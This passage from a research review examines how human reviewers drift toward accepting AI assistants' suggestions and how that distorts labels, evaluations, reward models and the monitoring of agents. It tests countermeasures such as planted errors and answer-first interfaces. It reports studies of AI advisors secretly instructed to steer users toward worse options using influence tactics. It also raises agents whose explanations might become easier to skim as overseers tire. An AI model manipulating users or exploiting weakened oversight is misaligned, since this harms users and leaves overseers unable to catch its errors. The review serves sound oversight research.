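People's overall accuracy hardly changed when they saw Sonnet's candidates, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell by about two-fifths. The share of human errors that were on questions Sonnet also got wrong rose from 59% without assistance to 72% with it. Human labels are most useful when people are right and Sonnet is wrong, and the share of all questions where this happened fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

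Some of the lost corrections involved dangerous behavior. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The share of these plans they misjudged rose from about 10% without assistance to 19% with Sonnet's candidates.

Raters saw Sonnet's candidates in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred, so they were not simply following a ranking. Yet when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about values. The wrong answers may have looked more plausible to people as well as to the model. If so, part of the effect is persuasion rather than strict deference, though the labels are less accurate either way.

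Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change. They sorted questions by the answer the model gave when working alone, which was not always the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. However, the fall on questions the model got wrong appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance, so it is less likely to be an accident of one design.

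Results from an earlier project were milder. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed raters the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where it had low confidence. Human accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. So assistance did not visibly make people worse at catching errors, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had already answered correctly. The reported significance levels suggest that the gap between the two gains could be due to chance. Low-confidence questions may also be an easy test of whether raters catch errors, since a model probably writes a more convincing explanation when it is confidently wrong.

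Both projects measured people with and without assistance at a single point in time. They support the claim that assistance can make human errors resemble the model's, but they do not show that the resemblance grows as people gain experience. That growth is an inference from the formula, and it holds only where undercorrection rises.

### Evaluation sets that favor the assistant

Developers score models against *evaluation sets*, collections of items whose labels they treat as correct. If reviewers produced those labels by checking a model's suggestions, that model has an advantage.

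Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how GPT-4's suggestions affected people's labels on a subjective task. Online workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when working without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when shown those themes as suggestions. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when working without help, and 38% when the software highlighted them in advance.

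GPT-4 then appeared much better at the task. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are true, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The score of Meta's Llama model also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its own suggestions had shaped the labels. The suggestions also changed the content of the dataset. Unassisted annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, so a health department reading the results would have drawn different conclusions about why people get vaccinated.

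Some of the change may be improvement. People choosing among 20 themes can overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them. Annotators also passed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. But labels from GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either model's labels agreed with those of unassisted people, which suggests that the two models apply the themes similarly to each other and differently from people. If so, using one model for suggestions and evaluating a different one would not remove the bias. Schroeder and colleagues had no set of correct labels, so they could not determine how much of the shift was error.

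An evaluation set can even put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a rival model gets right everything that the assistant in the worked example gets right, and half of what it gets wrong. Its true accuracy is 95%, against the assistant's 90%. For yes-or-no labels, the scores would be:

| | True accuracy | Score on labels from before drift | Score on labels from after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 90% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
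| Rival | 95% | 90.5% | 92.3% |

The early labels already shrink the rival's five-point lead over the assistant to one point, and the later labels put the assistant ahead. The order reverses when undercorrection passes 50%, because labelers then mark the rival wrong on most of the items that only it got right.

### Reward models and monitoring

A *reward model* learns from human judgments to score another model's outputs, and developers then train that other model to earn high scores. When labels on similar items conflict, the reward model tends to learn the majority label. Suppose the assistant always mislabels one kind of answer, such as polite answers that contain a false claim. If the share of these mistakes that reviewers keep rises from 40% to 60%, the share of correct labels falls from 60% to 40%, and a reward model that could have learned the correct rule is likely to learn the mistake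 instead. Scattered overcorrections do less harm, because correct labels on similar items outnumber them. These conclusions are inferred from the arithmetic and from how reward models learn. None of the annotation studies described here tested them by training a reward model on labels from before and after drift.

Ratings from users can also reward bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about purchases and personal problems. Two of the advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of them also used established influence tactics. In the financial scenarios, these two advisors shifted people's preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful. A developer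 who compared average ratings would see that the neutral advisor did better, at 97.5%, but most individual ratings of the harmful advisors would still count in their favor.

Deference can make a monitored system look safer than it is, because developers may estimate how often an agent misbehaves from how often reviewers flag it. If 1% of an agent's plans are unsafe and reviewers catch 89.7% of those, they correctly flag 9.0 plans per 1,000. Shi and colleagues measured a catch rate of 81.2% with Sonnet's assistance, which would reduce that number to 8.1. The agent would appear to misbehave about a tenth less often even though its behavior hadn't changed, and the team might respond by reviewing less.

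### Training a model on labels it influenced

As with the image-labeling tool described earlier, mistakes that annotators accept can become training data for the assistant's next version. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, warn that this could make models more confident in those mistakes. They measured whether annotators accepted incorrect suggestions, but not whether this affected later models.

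Eighteen clinicians each spent about eight hours marking medical concepts in doctors' notes and matching them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 terms. When the software only recommended terms for phrases they had selected, they generally noticed poor recommendations and searched for better ones. When it marked phrases in advance, they still corrected wrong terms, but they accepted some phrases that should not have been marked and added fewer of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough.

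The label-error formula covers only items for which the assistant makes a suggestion, so it leaves out missing additions, which are concepts that the assistant doesn't suggest and annotators don't add. In training, text containing an unmarked concept becomes an example of text with no concept in it. The next model is then less likely to suggest that concept to the next annotators.

For mistakes that the assistant does suggest, the loop can reduce the error rate. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10% of items, with half of the mistakes being copying errors and half rule errors. Reviewers keep 18% of the copying errors and 69% of the rule errors, as Beck's workers did. If the next model repeats only the mistakes that reviewers kept and makes no new ones, its error rate falls to 4.4%, but the share of mistakes that are rule errors rises from half to 79%. This harder mix alone raises average undercorrection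 from 43.5% to 58%, which a team could mistake for drift.

Drift slows this cleaning. If reviewers accepted everything, the cleaning would stop and the error rate would stay at 10%. The loop amplifies errors only if the new model adds to them, for instance by extending a mistake to similar items or exaggerating a slight imbalance in the labels.

### Judgments without a correct answer

Undercorrection is undefined for questions without an agreed answer, such as which of two replies is more respectful. Researchers can still measure the assistant's influence on these questions by randomly choosing which answer it suggests.

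*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a 2026 trial at Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used the company's Claude Code agent to analyze whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended expanding or ending the program. The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), one decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.

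A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know the agent had been assigned a side.

Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. That side was random, so anyone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. If participants either followed the agent or ignored it on each decision, they followed it on about 72% of decisions. Participants who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

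When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A project that asks annotators for written reasons would therefore have trouble telling which labels the assistant had influenced.

The agent may have persuaded participants with good arguments, which is not deference as this report defines it. But since the agent could make an honest case for either side, the outcome depended largely on which case people heard. Following the agent was also not foolish, because both options were defensible and choosing between them independently takes time. The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's assigned lean on that question shifted it by 17 points, which could be due to chance, although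 in an exploratory analysis the assigned leans together predicted 82% of recommendations. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

In the trial, different people's agents leaned in different directions. In ordinary use, many reviewers share one model, which probably leans the same way for all of them. Two reviewers who each independently side with that model 86% of the time would agree on 76% of two-option questions, and someone comparing their answers might mistake this for expert consensus. The trial's session lasted about an hour, so it shows strong influence at one time but not whether that influence would have been weaker on the first day or stronger after a year.

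### Biases that remain after the assistant has gone

If a team suspects deference and asks its reviewers to label some items without the assistant, those labels may not be independent either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated medical classification task with or without a biased AI system. People who had used the system kept making its characteristic errors after they moved to working alone. Participants who had worked alone from the start did not show this effect.

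Absorbing an assistant's bias differs from the loss of skill that some colonoscopy researchers suspect. Losing skill leads a reviewer to make more mistakes of every kind, but a reviewer who has absorbed a bias repeats the assistant's mistakes, even in labels that appear to have been made without its influence.

Glickman and Sharot studied how bias passes from people to AI systems and back, in experiments with 1,401 people. They trained AI systems on human judgments that leaned slightly one way, for example toward seeing a group of faces as sad. The AI systems amplified this bias, and new participants who interacted with them became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

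These experiments are the most direct evidence here that exposure to an assistant can change a person's own judgment, but their results may not apply directly to professional annotation. Participants in the invented medical task had little to go on besides the assistant's example, so they may have learned its rule as a student learns from a teacher. A pathologist with 20 years of cases has much more knowledge to check the assistant against. Judgments about ambiguous faces are also easy to shift because nothing in the picture clearly contradicts the AI. The experimental sessions also leave open whether the bias would survive weeks of other work or a single correction.

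Counting accepted suggestions may miss an assistant's influence on reviewers' views. PsyPost describes experiments in which people wrote about political topics such as the death penalty while an AI offered to complete their sentences. Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, said attitudes shifted even among participants who had not accepted the suggestions. In annotation, a reviewer could likewise reject a suggestion and still move toward the assistant's view on later items.

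### When greater deference is harmless or helpful

A good assistant can make growing deference beneficial. Reviewers also spoil right suggestions, and someone who defers more spoils fewer. Label errors fall overall whenever:

(1 − *p*) × rise in undercorrection < *p* × fall in overcorrection

In the worked example, undercorrection rises by 20 points and overcorrection falls by two, so the change is an improvement if the assistant is wrong on less than 9.1% of items. At 10%, the example sits just on the wrong side of the line. With the same change in the reviewer and different assistants, the results are:

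| Assistant's error rate | Label error before drift | Label error after drift | Wrong suggestions kept per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 80 → 120 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 40 → 60 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 20 → 30 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4 → 6 |

The rule also accounts for the results of Shi and colleagues. With Sonnet's candidates, human accuracy fell by 16.1 points where the model was wrong and rose by 7.3 where it was right. These changes would cancel out if the model were wrong on 31% of the questions. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%, so overall accuracy fell slightly. With Gemini's subtasks, the changes would cancel out at 44%. Gemini was wrong on about 37%, so accuracy rose. If raters reacted to a better model in the same way, either kind of assistance would raise the average accuracy of the labels.

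The assistant may also improve while people come to trust it more. If its error rate halves from 10% to 5% while undercorrection rises from 40% to 60%, the number of its mistakes that reach the labels falls from 40 per 1,000 items to 30. Undercorrection would have to reach 80% to cancel this improvement. Reviewing can also make labels worse than accepting everything the assistant suggests. At the reviewer's starting rates, this happens when the assistant is wrong less than 7.7% of the time.

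The Anthropic trial offers some support for relying on a capable assistant. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. People who let the agent make judgment calls for them probably also avoided many plain mistakes with its help.

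However, the formula counts every wrong label equally. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous and the assistant labels all 1,000 safe. The assistant is right 99% of the time, so by the formula, reviewers should accept every label, but they would then miss all 10 dangerous actions. A reviewer with the starting rates from the worked example would catch six of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Checking is worthwhile if missing a dangerous action is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, a condition that seems easy to meet in oversight.

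Labels that developers use to evaluate the assistant are another exception, because their value depends on reviewers being able to disagree with it. If reviewers accepted every suggestion, the assistant would score 100% against their labels whatever its true accuracy, and developers could not use the labels to detect a fall from 99% to 90%.

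## Tested ways to keep reviewers checking

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check more carefully, but mostly within a single session. The longest records come from airport security, where staff search X-ray images for weapons without AI suggestions. None of the studies shows that a measure kept undercorrection from rising over months among people who review an assistant's output. Planted errors have the strongest support, followed by asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the suggestion, then training with deliberate failures. The evidence on breaks is mixed, and a small bonus made no difference.

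### How planted errors work

Many airports use *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The procedure has three steps:

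1. The software selects some bags (2.9% at this airport, and 1% to 4% elsewhere) and projects a stored threat at a random position in the image.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software had projected one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the projection. If it had not, staff examine the bag further. As Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain, a message also appears when a screener misses a projection.
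3. The airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often over six months. European Union rules require extra training for anyone who falls below a minimum.

Annotation projects can plant errors in much the same way. In the second round of checking for WarBias, 9% of the cards that showed sentence sets were control cards, each with one planted error. Makovska and colleagues replaced the counter-stereotype with an irrelevant sentence or one from another set, put a stereotype where the unrelated sentence belonged, or misspelled a long word. These cards appeared at unpredictable positions, and volunteers who missed an error saw an explanation immediately.

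Volunteers flagged 80% of the planted errors in 109 reviews. They flagged a sentence in only 21% of their reviews of ordinary sets, so they were not rejecting everything. No comparison group worked without control cards, so the result does not show whether the planted errors kept volunteers alert. It also does not show whether detection changed over time.

The scoring may have weakened the incentive to be careful. A leaderboard ranked volunteers by the number of cards they reviewed multiplied by their accuracy on control cards. Someone who reviewed 200 cards at 70% accuracy would outrank someone who reviewed 150 at 90%.

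Reviewing planted errors also takes time. If the planted items already have trusted labels, reviewing them adds nothing to the dataset, so planting errors in 5% of items adds about 5% to the work. The team must then correct any planted errors that reviewers miss, or those errors will enter the dataset.

### Why more frequent errors can improve detection

Planting errors raises the error rate reviewers see, which can change how they search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 20% of 150 ordinary displays contained a target. Adding 50 displays that all contained one raised the overall share to 40%. Students then found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%, and spent about 5% longer on displays without a target.

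The gain did not depend reliably on whether students received feedback on the added displays, so the higher frequency of targets was probably the main cause. The group with feedback did better overall, but its advantage was similar in the block without added displays, where nobody received feedback. That advantage may therefore reflect a difference between the groups rather than an effect of the feedback.

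When every added display contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the more common target, but did not inspect more of the display. This suggests that if a labeling team plants only miscopied numbers, reviewers might get better at catching those but no better at catching misapplied rules. The team also couldn't use the planted errors to measure how often reviewers miss misapplied rules.

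False alarms stayed rare in these experiments, but letters are easier to judge than most labels. A reviewer who expects planted errors might start rejecting good suggestions. The airport records don't show whether this happens, because they don't separate mistaken alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as limits on liquids. A labeling team could measure how often reviewers reject good suggestions by including some it knows are right.

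Planted errors change how reviewers behave, so the undercorrection measured with them may not apply to work without them. If an assistant is wrong on 2% of items and a team plants errors in 5% of the rest, reviewers face an error rate of 6.9%. In the earlier cost-benefit example, checking was worthwhile above 6.7%, so the planted errors could lead a reviewer who rationally skips checks to start making them, provided that missing a planted error has consequences for the reviewer. If the team later stops planting errors, that reason to check disappears.

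### Recognizable and familiar plants

Planted errors measure ordinary checking only if reviewers cannot tell them from real errors. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images with projected threats. In 34% of the images, the threat was oddly positioned or the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Busy screeners would probably notice fewer of these signs, because the raters had spent an hour learning what to look for. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners who notice them might look for signs of projection instead of looking for weapons.

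Screeners may also come to recognize the planted images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two image libraries, each with about 1,000 images. Each object appeared in four views, so the libraries held roughly 500 objects in all. A screener who saw the average of 345 planted images per half-year would see 2,760 in four years, or each object five or six times. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, which would lower that number.

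Average hit rates rose over the four years and eventually approached the maximum. Screeners may have become more skilled or only more familiar with the planted threats, and the records don't show which. The rise shows that people can keep catching planted threats for years, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the plants kept them alert to real ones.

In about 1,180 covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Screeners who did better with projected threats also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with a 79% chance of finding the real item, a hit rate one standard deviation higher on projected threats was associated with a chance of about 85%. Hit rates on projected threats can therefore help identify stronger and weaker screeners, even though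 they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

Labeling teams can make planted errors more realistic by reusing the assistant's past mistakes. Teams should match the planted errors to the mix of errors in current work and stop using them before reviewers recognize them.

### How many planted errors it takes to detect drift

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a given change, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If undercorrection is *u*₁ in the first period and *u*₂ in the second, the number of planted errors needed in each period is approximately:

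*n* = 7.85 × [*u*₁(1 − *u*₁) + *u*₂(1 − *u*₂)] / (*u*₂ − *u*₁)²

The constant 7.85 reflects the two chosen probabilities. With errors planted in 5% of items and a pace of 60 items an hour, one reviewer would need:

| Rise in undercorrection | Planted errors per period | Items per period | Hours per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 1,900 | 32 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 7,700 | 128 |
| 40% to 45% | about 1,530 | about 30,600 | 510 |

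Measuring a large change in one person's undercorrection therefore takes most of a working week in each period, and measuring a change of five points takes months. Raising the insertion rate would shorten the wait, but it would use more of the reviewer's time and further alter their experience.

Groups reach these numbers much sooner. A team of 50 needs only about two planted errors per person in each period to reach 95, plus some more because people drift by different amounts. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used only one planted command for each of its 1,053 testers, which was enough to estimate the group's detection rate but not to show whether any one tester had changed.

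A team can detect a rise in its average undercorrection long before it can tell which reviewers are undercorrecting more. The average can also stay level while some reviewers become more careful and others less so. Testing each reviewer separately creates false alarms, since about one in 40 reviewers who haven't changed would seem to have become significantly more lenient by chance. A poor individual result is better treated as a reason to plant more errors than as proof of drift.

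Ranking reviewers also takes many planted items. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. At the airport, each screener had to see between 93 and 189 projections in a half-year for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, and between 159 and 324 to reach 0.8, the minimum usually recommended when results have consequences for individuals. The required number grew as hit rates rose, because screeners' scores became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few projections to reach 0.8.

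### Answering before seeing the suggestion

An answer-first interface hides the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design with 199 people who chose healthier meal ingredients with advice from a simulated AI. They also tested a forced wait and a version that showed advice only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

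In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of answering first in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but it might in annotation, where accepting a suggestion can take a second or two.

Labels can easily get worse when reviewers reject more suggestions, both correct and incorrect. For yes-or-no labels and an assistant that is right 90% of the time, a 10-point fall in undercorrection improves accuracy only if overcorrection rises by less than 1.1 points. The case for answer-first interfaces is therefore strongest when the assistant errs often, when missed errors are especially harmful, or when the labels will be used to evaluate the assistant.

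Committing to an answer before seeing advice doesn't stop people from switching when the advice is bad. Many of the chess players whose advice got worse switched this way, as did many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked for an answer first. If answering first reduces deference, those experiments may understate how much people defer in pre-annotation. They also don't show whether any reduction lasts. After several weeks, a reviewer might enter a careless first answer just to see the suggestion.

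### Training with deliberate failures

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check more after they have seen an aid fail. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults. One group encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the other learned only that the system could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it. Participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

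The experiment provides direct evidence that failures in training can increase checking. Because it had so few participants, it provides much weaker evidence about how many wrong recommendations people would later accept. The extra checking takes time. The experiment also did not follow people through months of work.

If trust works like a running estimate, the effect of failure training could fade quickly. Suppose a new reviewer expects 90% accuracy, gives that expectation the weight of 10 past cases, and then sees five failures in 10 training cases. The estimate falls to 70%. If the assistant is right on 95 of the next 100 items and the reviewer learns the outcomes, the estimate returns to 91% in less than two hours at 60 items an hour. Planted errors with feedback could serve as continuing failure training, but no study described here combines the two and tracks the result.

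### Breaks and workload

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In a four-month study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned screeners to keep the usual limit or work for up to 60 minutes. They analyzed the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions.

In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate for projected threats fell during a session only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Over the four months, this group's hit rate rose, so the longer sessions caused no visible cumulative decline.

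However, screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and sessions in this group averaged 35 minutes. Results from the final minutes therefore come mostly from people who still felt able to continue. The decline might be larger if hour-long sessions were compulsory.

Earlier studies that Buser and colleagues summarize also suggest that workload matters. In airport data that Meuter and Lacherez analyzed, screeners who viewed more than 5.4 images per minute found 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Detection stayed level at slower rates. In an hour-long laboratory task, Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference among novices who took 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wished.

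These results suggest that slowing the flow of work may matter as much as scheduling breaks. Screeners search for rare threats and do not judge suggestions, so the results cannot show whether rest reduces deference. An assistant might make the problem worse, because a tired person can easily keep up by accepting its suggestions.

### Payment and the effort of correcting

In their experiment with emissions tables, Jacob Beck and colleagues tested the effects of a bonus and of the effort needed to make corrections. Half of the 2,784 workers could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus offer had no consistent effect on accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection.

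The bonus was a weak incentive because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence on top of the £1.95 payment. Money also cannot help people who do not understand the rules. The result is evidence against small prizes for top performers, but not against paying people enough to take more time.

Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The extra step led workers to reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

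Overall accuracy therefore hid the change in the kinds of errors. Requiring a correction can look harmless, or even useful, while more of the assistant's mistakes end up in the labels. Making agreement take as much work as correction, for example by having workers enter the figure either way, would remove the shortcut of agreeing but slow down every item. Each worker reviewed only 10 tables, so the experiment cannot show whether the temptation to avoid corrections grows over a long day.

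### Withholding some suggestions

A team can hide the assistant's suggestions on a random sample of items but still record them. Reviewers then practice working alone, and the team can compare how often their labels match hidden and visible suggestions. If they match 85% of hidden suggestions and 93% of visible ones, seeing the suggestion raises agreement by 8 percentage points. This comparison measures the assistant's influence without needing the right answers, but it doesn't show whether that influence helps.

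Detecting a change this way takes more work than using planted errors. To detect a rise in the gap from 8 to 14 points, a team would need to hide roughly 560 suggestions in each period, which would require about 11,000 items per period if it hid suggestions on 5% of them. Reviewers would also lose any time the hidden suggestions would have saved them.

None of the studies described here tests whether randomly withholding suggestions reduces deference. Wang and Baiocchi's warning about carry-over also applies, because a reviewer who has absorbed the assistant's habits may reproduce them when the suggestion is hidden. The gap between labels made with and without suggestions would then shrink as the assistant's influence became more lasting. Comparing the labels made without suggestions to those of people who have never used the assistant would reveal this.

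### Rotation, streak audits and other proposals

Yu and colleagues propose three measures but did not test them. Reviewers would rotate so that no one handles too large a share of AI-written code. They would also see how their approval rates have changed, alongside later defects. After a long run of approvals, someone else would inspect the work.

Rotating reviewers could keep deference low if time away from the assistant restores checking. But if deference rises with every suggestion a person sees and never falls, sharing the work among four reviewers only makes the same rise take four times as long. Rotation could also prevent reviewers from learning where the assistant tends to fail, something the radiologists in Thailand said they had done.

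It is hard to tell from a streak audit whether a reviewer is lenient or the assistant is good. The reviewer in the worked example initially accepts 89.5% of suggestions, so a run of 50 acceptances would occur by chance about once every 2,400 items. After the reviewer drifts to 93.3% acceptance, such a run would occur about every 460 items. But if the reviewer did not drift and the assistant's error rate halved from 10% to 5%, acceptance would rise to 92.3% and a run would occur about every 720 items. Streaks are therefore useful for choosing which items to recheck, but only the recheck can show whether the approvals were mistakes.

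Mitchell and colleagues propose a broader set of measures, including planting errors, having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, enforcing breaks, scheduling regular practice without AI, and auditing past decisions. Missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest monitoring whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. They draw on earlier research for several of these ideas but do not test the combination.

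One argument for breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits is that they remain effective as a reviewer's judgment declines, because they do not depend on the reviewer noticing the problem. This is plausible for detecting a decline, but the measures may not reverse it. A reviewer who returns from a compulsory break to the same backlog may still approve everything quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. Reviewers may then look more vigilant while making the labels worse. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers count long approval streaks can break them by rejecting an occasional good suggestion, and one who fears missing a planted error may reject anything doubtful.
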